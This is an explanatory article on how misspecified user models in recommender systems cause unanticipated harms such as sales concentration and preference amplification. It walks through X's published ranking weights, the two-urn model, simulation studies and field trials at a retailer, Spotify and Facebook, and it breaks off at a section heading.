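# Unanticipated harms from misspecified user models in recommender systems

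## How recommenders model their users

A recommender system is software that picks which few items a particular person will see from far more than anyone could look through. In the 1990s, they helped people cope with the articles, songs and videos they received over email lists. Today they choose what appears on the home pages of YouTube, Netflix and TikTok, in the "For You" feed of X (formerly Twitter), and among the suggested products in online shops.

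A recommender's user model is its account of what people want and how they will respond to the items it shows them. Engineers choose some parts of this model explicitly, such as when they decide that a reply should count for more than a like. Other parts are built into the mathematics, and nobody may have recognized them as claims about people. For example, a method that stores one fixed list of tastes per person works as intended only if those tastes don't change. Every user model leaves something out, and often the harm is a few dull suggestions. The harm can be much worse when the system acts on the same omission for millions of people and uses their recorded responses to decide what to show them next.

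### From candidates to a ranked list

Most large recommenders work in stages. A fast search first narrows the catalogue, which may hold millions of items, to hundreds or thousands of candidates. A slower, more accurate model then predicts whether the user would click, like, buy or finish watching each candidate. Such behaviour, when recorded, is called engagement. A formula combines the predictions into a single score, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. The system sorts the candidates by score, applies some rules (such as a limit on items from one seller) and displays the top of the list. It logs what people do with that list, and engineers train the next version of the model on the logs. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that becomes data for later recommendations.

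X is unusually open about its ranker. It released code for the current version in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that outside researchers found this first release of little use for understanding how the platform works. A release in August was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, although X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

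*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough prepared with AI help, follows one request through the August code. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from a search of the wider platform. A model named Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that the viewer will take a given action, such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting the post, copying its link, or following, muting or blocking its author. A few are quantities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. Each prediction has a weight, such as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report. The system keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows 35. The extra posts allow for some failing a later visibility check.

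An example with invented probabilities illustrates the effect of the weights. If a viewer will like a post with probability 0.10, reply to it with probability 0.01 and report it with probability 0.0001, these terms contribute 0.05, 0.05 and −0.0234, for a total score of 0.0766. The same viewer is less likely to like a second post (0.04), but three times as likely to reply to it (0.03) and to report it (0.0003). The second post scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.0702 = 0.0998, so it ranks higher. The score does not depend on whether the replies thank or insult the author.

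The code adjusts this sum to get the final score. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and reduces each further post by the same author, to 62.5% of its score for the second and 43.75% for the third. A last step gives up some score to increase variety.

X describes Phoenix as a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and in the documentation of an earlier release, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This may be true of how the system represents posts and people, but the weights are still constants in a configuration file, and that file contains much of what X assumes about its users. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another unofficial and AI-assisted reading, gives the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early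 November and −55.72 at the start of December. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly ten per cent, which looks more like tuning by trial than like a measurement of how much people dislike unwanted posts. The two readings disagree on the number of predictions, with Mick counting 31 scores. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, on the platform's 2023 release, noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already updated its published file once.

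Mick also describes a change relevant to the worked example. X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks, and it says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. The public code is missing one switch, so outsiders cannot confirm that the rule is active. If it is, X's user model now treats a reply as a good sign only when the post isn't labeled as fishing for replies.

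### Where the predictions come from

A policy is a rule for choosing items based on what the system has recorded about a user. Designers build policies with a few methods, each based on its own assumptions about the user.

Most systems start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and items. The closer a user's list is to an item's, the greater the user's predicted interest in that item. The numbers need not have readable meanings, though one might happen to track how much violence a film contains or how much a viewer tolerates.

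Matrix factorization is the classic way to compute embeddings. It starts with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every item, with ratings in only a few cells. It then fits a list of numbers *p* for each user and *q* for each item so that the product *p · q* (the sum of the products of matching entries) is as close as possible to the known ratings. The same product predicts the rating in every empty cell. With 10,000 users, 5,000 items and twenty numbers per list, the method represents a table of 50 million cells with 300,000 numbers. This works well only if people's tastes vary along a modest number of shared dimensions. Newer "two-tower" systems compute the lists with neural networks, one for users and one for items.

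A bandit algorithm, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, learns by trial and error. Each item is treated as a machine with an unknown average payout, such as a click rate. The algorithm must divide its plays between machines that have paid well so far and machines it has little information about. The textbook version assumes that playing the machines does not change their payout rates. X's code includes an optional bandit, off by default, that picks new posts to try out by sampling from a range of plausible like rates.

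Reinforcement learning extends this to sequences. At each step, the algorithm receives a description of the user's current state, picks an item and receives a reward, and the user moves to a new state. Training favours policies with a high total reward over the whole sequence, so the algorithm can make a weak recommendation now if it leads to better rewards later. Training takes more trials than a company would want to run on its customers, so developers often use simulators, and the policy inherits the simulator's assumptions about people.

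### Wrong in a way that data cannot repair

A model can predict badly for several reasons, and the remedies differ. One reason is noise in people's behavior. Someone who enjoys a series may skip tonight's episode because the phone rang, but a sound model's predictions will still be right on average. A model may also have too little data. A shop can predict almost nothing about a customer who arrived a minute ago, but its estimates improve as the customer browses.

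A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can make it match the real process. Suppose a music service assumes each listener has a fixed probability of enjoying a given song, but real listeners tire of a song with repetition. More data will only make the estimate a more precise average over listeners who are new to the song and those who are tired of it, and it will be wrong for both. That average also depends on how often the service played the song. Because the recommender partly determines the data its engineers use to check the model, a misspecified model can look well calibrated until the recommendation policy changes.

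*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sets out to state this difficulty formally. It criticizes matrix factorization and two-tower systems for treating the user's embedding as fixed, which leaves out the influence of the recommendations on the user. Retraining does not fully solve this problem. Phoenix, for instance, combines a stored embedding with the viewer's recent history, so its output follows a change in behaviour, but following a change after it happens is different from predicting that a recommendation will cause one.

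### Two systems, each feeding the other

Dean and colleagues describe a user as a dynamical system, that is, a quantity that changes step by step according to a rule. At time *t* the user has an internal state *x*, which might stand for tastes, opinions or patience. The user receives an input *u*, the recommendation, and is subject to a disturbance *w*, which covers chance and outside events. Two functions complete the description:

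*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

*y*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

The function *f* gives the user's next state, and *g* gives the output *y*, which is what the platform can observe, such as a click, a rating or minutes of viewing. The recommender has the same form. Its state is its current estimates, its *f* updates them, and its *g* picks an item. The two are coupled because the recommender's output is the user's input, and the user's output is the recommender's next input.

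The framework is useful only if the user's *f* really depends on what the recommender shows. If it doesn't, there can still be a feedback loop, because the recommender's estimates keep changing with the data, but the user stays the same. A change in tastes caused by recommendations is called preference drift. In many of the models that Dean and colleagues survey, tastes move towards the recommended content; in others, they move away from it, or the user gets bored.

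Their own illustration is a model of boredom with a single viewer. The state *x* is the viewer's attention span. The input is the quality *q* of the recommended video, and the output is watch time. Attention halves at each step and then gains whatever the video's quality supplies, while watch time is the product of quality and attention:

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.5 *x*(*t*) + *q*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *q*(*t*) · *x*(*t*)

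Put in some numbers, and leave out the noise. If the service always shows videos of quality 1, attention settles at the value that reproduces itself, *x* = 0.5*x* + 1, which gives *x* = 2. Watch time is then 1 × 2 = 2. An analyst who treats attention as fixed would conclude from these data that watch time is always twice the quality. Now the service cuts costs and shows videos of quality 0.5. The analyst predicts a watch time of 1. What happens instead is this:

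| Step | Quality | Attention | Watch time | Prediction with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Settled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Watch time ends at half the forecast, but the forecast is exactly right at step 1, before attention has had time to fall. A short trial of the cheaper videos would therefore have seemed to confirm the wrong model.

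Refitting the model would not fix the problem either. With equal amounts of settled data from both periods, the best single multiplier by least squares is 1.8, which predicts 1.8 where the true value is 2 and 0.9 where it is 0.5. A different mix of videos would give a different best multiplier. The curve watch time = 2*q*² fits every settled value perfectly but gets the transition wrong, forecasting 0.5 at step 1, when the viewer actually watches for 1. Whatever curve it uses, a model without a changing state can match either this viewer's settled watch time or their initial response, but not both.

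### What the models take for granted

Boredom is only one omission. Five assumptions matter most for the cases that follow.

- Purchases reveal taste. A shop's recommender counts a sale as evidence of what the buyer likes, even if the buyer came across the product only because the recommender displayed it.
- Tastes stay fixed. In the notation above, the user's *f* returns the old state whatever the input.
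- Engagement equals utility, where utility is how good an outcome is for the user by the user's own considered judgment. A weighted sum of predicted clicks and replies is a sensible target only if this is at least roughly true.
- Users do not react to the algorithm. They never hold back a click to keep a subject out of their feed, and they do not leave.
- Users are alike. In X's published formula a reply to a stranger's post has the same weight for a viewer who enjoys arguments as for one who regrets them the next morning.

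Few engineers would claim that these assumptions are literally true. They remain in use because they are convenient and because systems built on them often perform well on the platform's metrics, which mostly measure engagement.

### Harm, surprise and evidence

Harm here means an outcome that lowers users' utility or damages others who depend on the system, such as sellers and creators whose work users no longer see. A fall in engagement is not in itself a harm, since the bored viewer in the example may have found something better to do. Engagement can also rise while users come to regret the time they spent.

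A harm is unanticipated if the user model behind the design gave no reason to expect it, even if some employees had misgivings. Dean and colleagues name clickbait, addiction and radicalization as unintended consequences of deployed recommenders, but their position paper cites studies of these effects and does not test them.

The evidence comes from proofs, simulations, and measurements of real users. A proof shows that a conclusion holds whenever its stated assumptions about users and the algorithm hold. A simulation runs a recommender on programs that stand in for people and records what happens in those runs. Measurements of real users, from experiments or logs, show what people did on a particular platform at a particular time.

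Proofs and simulations both rely on the researcher's own user model, which can be misspecified just as the recommender's can. Measurement is less exposed to this problem, but researchers must still decide what to record, and a study that records only watch time will miss a loss of utility that leaves watch time unchanged. Measurement is also less common. In the work on mutual influence that Dean and colleagues reviewed, most papers used their models to anticipate or control effects on society, and few used them to monitor interactions between a working recommender and its users.

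## Sales concentration when recommended purchases count as taste

A shop's recommender counts purchases as evidence of taste, but many of them follow its own recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, cite estimates from 2008 that nearly 35% of sales at Amazon and 60% of choices on Netflix began with a recommendation. Many of those people would have found the same thing anyway, but the records do not show which ones. If the user model does not account for the effect of recommendations, the system counts some of that effect as demand.

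### Niches or hits

When online catalogues outgrew the shelves of any physical shop, people disagreed about how recommenders would affect sales. In *The Long Tail* (2006), Chris Anderson expected them mainly to lead people from familiar hits to niche products they didn't know. A few researchers worried that collaborative filters would do the opposite. These filters recommend what similar customers bought or liked and use no information about the products themselves. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" is the best-known example. Such a filter cannot suggest a product that nobody has bought yet, even if it would suit someone well.

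Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, took up the dispute with a proof and a simulation. They wanted to know how a recommender changes sales diversity, which is how evenly customers spread their purchases over a fixed range of products. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists more often apply to wealth. Sort the products from worst-selling to best-selling, and let *L*(*u*) be the share of all sales that comes from the bottom fraction *u* of products. Then

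*G* = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*u*) d*u*

*G* is 0 when all products sell equally, and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all the sales. For two products with sales shares *s* and 1 − *s*, *G* is |*s* − ½|. If *G* is higher with a recommender than without it, the recommender has a concentration bias.

### The two-urn model

The proof concerns a market where similar customers in a line each buy one of two products, white or black. Two urns of coloured balls represent the process.

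The first urn represents the customers' own preference. A fraction *p* of its balls are white, so a customer without advice buys white with probability *p*. The second urn holds the sales history and starts with one ball of each colour. Each customer draws a ball from the first urn, which is the choice they would make alone. The recommender then recommends the majority colour in the second urn, or tosses a coin if there is a tie. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability *r* and otherwise keeps their own choice. A copy of the ball they choose goes into the second urn before the next customer arrives.

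While black is in the lead, a customer buys white only by ignoring the recommendation and preferring white. While white is in the lead, everyone who accepts the recommendation buys white as well. The chance that the next sale is white is therefore

*l* = *p*(1 − *r*) when black leads

*h* = *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* when white leads

and halfway between the two, *m* = (*l* + *h*)/2, when they are tied. If one colour keeps the lead for good, white's share of all sales settles at the matching value, *l* or *h*. Fleder and Hosanagar proved that one colour always does take a permanent lead in the end. Black can hold one only if *l* is below ½, and white only if *h* is above ½. For some values of *p* and *r* the winner is therefore certain, and for the rest either product can win.

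With a strong preference for white (*p* = 0.90) and a fairly weak recommender (*r* = 0.25), *l* is 0.675, so white outsells black even while the system is recommending black, and black cannot stay ahead. White's share rises to *h* = 0.925, from 0.90 without a recommender.

With *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.75, *l* is 0.1375 and *h* is 0.8875, so white ends up with either 14% or 89% of the market. If it ends up with 14%, an analyst who reads sales as taste will conclude that customers strongly prefer black, even though 55% of them would choose white without a recommendation. Every further sale will make this mistaken estimate more precise. The analyst has no record of the recommendations. Someone who knew that the shop had recommended black all along, and that customers accept three recommendations in four, could divide 0.1375 by 0.25 and recover the true 0.55.

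### How often the less liked product wins

The proof also gives the odds of each outcome. Let *D* be the number of white sales minus the number of black sales. *D* is a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by one with each sale.

Suppose white is one sale ahead, and let *q* be the chance that *D* ever falls back to zero. Either the next sale is black, with probability 1 − *h*, or it is white and *D* must then fall by two steps, each with chance *q*. So

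*q* = (1 − *h*) + *h* *q*²

The solutions are 1 and (1 − *h*)/*h*, and the smaller one is correct when *h* is above ½. Once white is one sale ahead, it is therefore caught with probability 0.1125/0.8875 = 0.127 and stays ahead forever with probability 0.873. By the same argument, once black is one sale ahead, it is caught with probability *l*/(1 − *l*) = 0.159 and stays ahead forever with probability 0.841.

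From a tie, the next sale is white with probability *m* = 0.5125. White therefore takes a permanent lead straight away with probability 0.5125 × 0.873 = 0.448, and black does so with probability 0.4875 × 0.841 = 0.410. In the remaining 14% of cases the two draw level again and the contest starts afresh with the same odds. The chance that black eventually wins is

0.410 / (0.410 + 0.448) ≈ 0.478

The less liked product wins about 48% of the time. Customers' preference barely matters, because it raises the preferred product's chance of making the first sale only from 50% to 51%, and the recommender then mostly reinforces that first result. Taste matters more when the recommender is weaker. At *p* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.50 the less liked product wins 27% of the time, and at *p* = 0.60 and *r* = 0.25 it wins 19% of the time.

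In that last case, a win for black makes the market more even, because white ends with 45% of sales instead of 60%. Concentration still rises on average, because white usually wins and then takes 70%. Fleder and Hosanagar found a net increase for most combinations of *p* and *r*. They found exceptions at extreme values, which they attribute largely to the one white ball and one black ball that start the sales history.

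The proof covers a single group of similar customers, and its conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for a whole shop. In a shop with many such groups, each with its own sales history and with *p* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.75, white would win in 52% of the groups and black in 48%. White would make up about 53% of the shop's total sales, so sales would be split slightly more evenly than without the recommender. The shop as a whole would have no hit, even though every group would have one. Whether real filters produce shop-wide hits depends on how much the groups overlap, which the two-urn model leaves out.

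### Fifty customers and working algorithms

The simulation let groups of similar customers form and change as purchases came in. It also dropped the assumptions that there are only two products, that all customers have the same preferences, that they know about every product and that they must buy something each time. It kept the range of products and customers' tastes fixed, so none of the concentration it produced comes from people learning to like the hits.

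Fleder and Hosanagar placed 50 customers and 50 products at random on a two-dimensional map, where customers prefer nearby products. Each customer initially knows many of the mainstream products near the centre of the map and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes the customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily makes that product more prominent. The customer then buys one product or nothing according to a multinomial logit model, in which the chance of buying a product is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its attractiveness. Attractiveness is −10 times the logarithm of the product's distance from the customer, plus 5 if the shop has just recommended it. A recommended product can therefore be about 1.65 times as far from the customer as an unrecommended one and still be equally likely to sell. The factor of 10 is justified by the Gini coefficient it produces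 without recommendations, 0.72, which is close to published estimates for online clothing, books and music albums.

They first tried two filters. The basic one finds the customers whose past purchases are most similar and recommends the product most popular among them. The second divides each product's popularity in that group by its sales in the whole shop, to avoid suggesting things everyone knows. People in the industry had told them this discounting was common. The averages over 1,000 random maps were as follows.

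| | No recommender | Basic filter | Filter with popularity discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each customer knows of | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

The discount is meant to push people towards less obvious products, and it did. Each customer learned of more products and bought a wider range. Yet sales across the shop still became more concentrated in 84% of the runs (last column), which surprised the researchers.

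Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Four people, each with a different favourite product, buy two units of their favourite, so all four products sell two units and the Gini is 0. A recommender then persuades each person to replace one purchase with something new. Three switch to product A, and the person whose favourite was A switches to B. Everyone now buys two kinds of product instead of one, and has good reason to feel that the recommender has broadened their horizons. But the products now sell 4, 2, 1 and 1 units, and the Gini is 0.31. This may be why users described broader tastes while the aggregate figures showed more concentrated sales.

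The results depend on how strong the recommendations are and what they replace. When recommendations informed customers without making products more prominent, the basic filter raised the Gini by only 1.4% and the discounted one lowered it by 1.4%. A list of the five best-selling products concentrated sales more than either filter, with a Gini of 0.85, so sales would become more diverse if a shop replaced such a list with a filter. Anderson and his critics could therefore both have been right if they had different starting points in mind. When customers quickly tired of what they had bought, and this boredom was twice as strong as the effect of a recommendation, the discounted filter lowered the Gini by 0.03, but the basic one still raised it by 0.05.

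Fleder and Hosanagar also checked whether recommendations left customers better off. Weak recommendations did, because they helped customers find products closer to their tastes, and the shop also sold more. With strong recommendations the shop still sold more, but customers bought products further from their tastes, because the recommended item was easier to pick than a slightly better one. Whether that is a loss of utility depends on what else people value, and Fleder and Hosanagar point out that people also value saving time and having seen the same film as their friends.

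### Retraining on the system's own effects

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the same omission from the engineers' side. They use "algorithmic confounding" to describe what happens when engineers train a recommender on behaviour that an earlier recommender influenced, without accounting for that influence. It also affects testing. If engineers compare two algorithms on old records, the one that more closely resembles the old recommender has an advantage, because people could most easily click on what that recommender showed them.

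Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. In one version, the recommendation algorithms trained once, after 50 steps without recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. The study compared algorithms based on popularity, content, social ties and matrix factorization with an "ideal" recommender that ranks items by their true utility to each user. The ideal recommender also makes similar people behave similarly, so only similarity beyond that level counts against the real algorithms.

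They reported that the feedback loop makes users' behaviour more alike than their preferences justify, that more rounds of retraining strengthen the effect, and that utility does not increase. Users who got less utility than others tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most, which suggests that the system was steering people with unusual tastes towards choices that did not suit them.

The results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose. On average, these users already know 98% of the utility an item will give them, so they hardly need advice. But they multiply that known utility by the item's rank in the list raised to the power −0.8, so an item in tenth place must have more than six times the known utility of the item in first place before a user will pick it instead. People click more on items near the top, and Chaney and colleagues say their results held for other forms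 of the rank effect. Still, a poor ranking is bound to do damage when users know what they want but follow the ranking anyway.

Other researchers have since rerun the experiment. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a tool for simulating the social effects of recommenders, ran 400 trials per algorithm in each training mode, compared with ten in the original, to average out random noise. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) found that the result also depends on how users are paired when measuring convergence, a problem that more trials cannot fix. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated what fraction of the items consumed by either had been consumed by both. They chose the pairs using the algorithm's current estimate of users' preferences, which changes with every retraining. With pairs chosen this way, the rerun also found that every recommender made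 users more alike than the ideal one did. This was no longer true when pairs were based on users' true preferences, which stay the same throughout. *Simulation as Experiment* acknowledges that both definitions are reasonable, but a result that holds under only one of them is weaker than the general claim that recommenders homogenize behaviour.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2020), by Guy Aridor, Duarte Gonçalves and Shan Sikdar, changes a different part of the researcher's user model. Its simulated users are unsure what each item is worth to them and believe that similar items have similar value. Someone who enjoys one item becomes more hopeful and more certain about similar items, and because these users dislike risk, they tend to choose those items next. Their consumption narrows even without a recommender, so narrowing over time is not in itself evidence against one. Recommendations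 widen what each person consumes by giving them information about less similar items, but part of that information concerns qualities that everyone values, so different people end up consuming the same items. Fleder and Hosanagar found the same pattern with their discounted filter, for a different reason.

### Tests on real customers

All of the work above relies on invented users. Lee and Hosanagar instead had data from a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, covering 82,290 products and 1,138,238 people. Some customers saw recommendations from a collaborative filter and others saw none, but both groups had the same range of products. Earlier field studies had mostly compared websites with catalogues, or one period with another, and could not separate the recommender's effect from the effects of search tools and other differences.

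The main prediction held across a wide range of product categories: among customers who saw recommendations, sales were more concentrated. The split between individual and aggregate diversity also appeared in real data. In some cases, individuals bought a wider range of products while sales as a whole became less diverse. When Lee and Hosanagar examined which products these people bought, they found that recommendations led people to explore, but that similar people explored the same products.

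Filters that used purchases ("customers who bought this also bought") had a larger effect than filters that used page views. One would expect this if the harm comes from counting recommended purchases as taste, but it isn't proof, because the two kinds of filter also recommend different things. Purchase data tend to bring up products that go together, such as a camera and a case, while viewing data tend to bring up alternatives to the product viewed.

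Niche products sold more with recommendations, a finding that corrects the earlier models. They still lost market share because popular products gained more. If a hit goes from 1,000 sales to 1,300 and a niche product from 10 to 11, the niche product's sales rise 10% while its share falls from 0.99% to 0.84%. The two-urn model could not have produced this result, because every customer in it makes exactly one purchase, so one product's gain is always the other's loss.

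The field experiment does not establish that recommenders always concentrate sales. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes a randomized trial at Spotify in which some users saw podcasts chosen to fit their music listening and others saw the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. The personalized group streamed more podcasts. Each person's streams became less diverse, while streams across the group became more diverse. Both changes are the reverse of those in the shop simulation. At least part of the difference is explained by what the control group saw, which was close to a best-seller list. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted that a filter would increase overall diversity when it replaced such a list. Personalized recommendations also seem to have changed what people streamed in parts of the app outside the experiment, so a platform cannot get clean evidence of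 taste just by discarding the clicks on recommended items.

### Monthly retraining and partial adoption

Experiments of this kind compare groups over a limited period, but the feedback loop may take years to have its full effect. Two recent simulations start from real purchase histories and cover 24 months. In both, a user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20 with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains each month on the resulting purchases. The first, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), used Amazon data. As adoption rose from none to complete, individual purchases became more diverse under every algorithm while collective purchases became less diverse under most of them, a split also seen in earlier work.

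A few months later, the same group revisited that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), adding listening records from the music site Last.fm and testing eight algorithms. On the Amazon data, higher adoption generally concentrated sales. The effect was sharp with SpectralCF, which raised the Gini for the whole market from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption went from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% while those of electrical outlets fell by 86.4%. The "items" in these data appear to be product categories, so the figures may not carry over to competition between individual products. ItemKNN, a simple item-based filter and the algorithm most similar to the one in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, had the mildest effect. On the Last.fm data, concentration changed little under any algorithm, and ItemKNN under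 full adoption gave the largest gains in diversity for individuals and for the group.

The concentration result therefore holds under retraining and partial adoption, but it is not general, because it depends on the algorithm and the market. Convergence between users is even less robust. On the Amazon data, three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases, while on Last.fm the largest increase was about 15%.

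Barlacchi and colleagues also argue that the rise in individual diversity is illusory, because when they held adoption fixed and followed users month by month, individual diversity fell steadily. But it fell at every adoption rate, which is a reason to doubt that the recommender caused the fall. Users who relied more on recommendations began with more diverse consumption, and their diversity then declined along much the same path as everyone else's. The simulated users' independent choices could account for much of the decline, since 40% of the items they consider are their own past favourites and another 40% are general best-sellers. Measuring a recommender's effect requires comparing people who use it more with people who use it less at the same point in time. On Last.fm, that comparison shows a sharp rise in individual diversity but little change in concentration. On Amazon, it shows a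 clear rise in concentration for most algorithms but only a mild change in individual diversity.

Their measure of individual diversity is also odd. It is a Gini coefficient calculated only over the items a person has already consumed, so someone who buys ten different things once each gets the same perfect score of 0 as someone who buys one thing ten times. It measures how evenly people divide their purchases among familiar items, so it can improve without anyone trying anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this for SpectralCF on Last.fm, where they attribute the apparent gain to users shifting their attention among music they already played.

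In the two-urn model, a product most people like less can win nearly half the time, but this claim remains untested in a working shop. A shop has only one sales history, so nobody can see which product would have won if the first few sales had gone differently. The closest evidence Fleder and Hosanagar cite is an experiment in an artificial cultural market, published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006. Fleder and Hosanagar describe its results for best-seller lists as similar to their own.

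There is less evidence of harm to buyers than of harm to sellers. Lee and Hosanagar measured a loss of market share for niche products, though sales rose. In the simulations, customers sometimes ended up with products that suited them less, but the retailer's records of views and purchases cannot show whether this happened to its customers. Sales data do not distinguish purchases that people regret from those they are glad of, and the recommender will use both to choose what to suggest next.

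## Feeds that assume preferences stay fixed

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, customers' tastes stayed the same no matter how often the shop recommended a popular product. Real people may come to like what a feed shows them. A recommender that assumes tastes are fixed can still track this change, because it updates its estimates from users' clicks. But its designers will see the new estimates only as more accurate measurements of the same tastes.

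In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) modelled this process and then ran a trial on Facebook's video recommender. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook. The team uses "preference amplification" to mean that a person's interests narrow towards the recommended content. In the team's example, someone curious about objectionable videos responds well to a few, the system recommends more, and the person may eventually go looking for them.

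### A taste that stays ahead of the estimate

The recommender in their model uses a form of matrix factorization. It gives each item a score *s* = *u · x*, the dot product of the user's list *u* and the item's fixed list *x*. It predicts that the user will respond well to the item with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), so a score of zero means 50%. It picks items at random with probability proportional to *e*^(β*s*), so when β is large, it almost always picks the item with the highest score. After each response, it adjusts *u* slightly to reduce its prediction error.

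The user's true probability of responding well is

σ(*s*) + γ · α · *r*(*s*), with *r*(*s*) = 2.33 *s* *e*^(−*s*²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α is the distance from the prediction to certainty (1 − σ(*s*) for a positive score, σ(*s*) for a negative one). The drift function *r* is zero for an item the user is indifferent to, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and then declines, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change them.

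The true probability is therefore always a little farther from 50% than the prediction. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.1, the system predicts 52.5%, but the user responds well 58% of the time. The system raises the score to close the gap, but this also raises the true probability, so the prediction is again too low.

On average, one update is

*u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) + Σ *c*ₓ (*u*(*t*) *· x*) *x*

where every *c*ₓ is positive. Squaring both sides shows that the squared length of *u* grows by at least 2 Σ *c*ₓ (*u · x*)². That sum is positive unless the user scores zero on every item in the catalogue. Kalimeris and colleagues rule this out with one condition, that the items' lists vary in every dimension the system uses ("full rank"), which most catalogues would meet. The only resting point is then *u* = 0, a user indifferent to everything, and from any other start the estimated tastes grow stronger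 at every step. No minimum level of sensitivity is needed.

The proof does not give the rate at which the score grows, which Kalimeris and colleagues list as an open problem. For a single item with *x* = 1, a starting score of 0.1, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the predicted probability climbs from 52.5% to 78% in ten steps and to 91% in 200, but takes roughly 5,500 steps to reach 95%. The score never stops growing, but it slows so much that for practical purposes it stalls.

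They also make the stronger claim that, for items with uncorrelated features, every item's score moves away from zero and keeps its sign. The proof uses an identity that holds only when the catalogue has no more items than dimensions, and the claim fails for three items in two dimensions. In one counterexample, the items point 120° apart, each with length 0.816, and the user's preference vector has length 1 and points 31° from the first item, toward the second. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the second item's score goes from 0.014 to −0.008 in one step, because the user's growing interest in the first item pulls it across zero. So tastes get stronger overall, but a weak interest can turn into a dislike.

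A bigger limitation is how the model defines the user. It defines a person's true preference for a video in terms of the system's score, so the preference shifts whenever the score does, even if the person has never seen the video. The model cannot represent someone with strong tastes that the system has not yet discovered. The proof shows what a learner does when a person's taste is always slightly ahead of the learner's estimate, but it does not establish whether people's tastes behave this way.

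### Simulations and a trial on Facebook video

The simulations used 15 dimensions and either 100,000 invented items or real ratings of films (MovieLens) and songs (Yahoo). The real data supplied only the items and the starting tastes of the 50 most active users in each dataset. The drift came from the formula. In every case, *u* kept growing, predicted responses moved towards 0% or 100%, and recommendations concentrated on items that matched the user's initial tastes. They concentrated faster when β was larger. When the researchers replaced the average update with 30 random responses per step, tastes still polarized, but the concentration of recommendations was less evident and varied greatly with the starting point.

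In another set of runs, 1% of the items were "problematic" and the simulated users initially leaned towards them. Even when these items were cut to 0.1% of the catalogue, the system showed them more and more often. Ordinary items that resembled them served as a bridge, much as borderline videos might on a real platform. Slower learning reduced the narrowing, but this follows from how the model defines taste, which makes users drift slowly when the system learns slowly.

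Facebook selected people for the trial if a classifier had flagged more than 25% of the videos they saw, averaged over a week, as borderline nudity. These videos broke no rules, but people might find them objectionable after repeated exposure. For three weeks, Facebook multiplied the videos' ranking scores by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 people and kept the usual ranking for a control group of the same size. Both groups began with about the same exposure. The treatment group then saw progressively less borderline content, a statistically significant difference, and its likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%.

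The rise in engagement is the more surprising result. If the ranking scores had accurately predicted what these people would respond to, cutting some scores by 90% should have reduced engagement. Facebook's model apparently scored borderline videos too high for the people who saw most of them.

The trial does not show whether anyone's taste changed. The demotion reduces exposure by design. The gap may have widened because people lost interest in the videos, but it would also have widened if their interest stayed the same and the recommender lowered its estimates because it had fewer clicks on such videos to learn from. To separate these explanations, Facebook could have lifted the demotion after three weeks, shown both groups the same videos and compared what they chose. The paper reports no such follow-up.

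### Interest without bound

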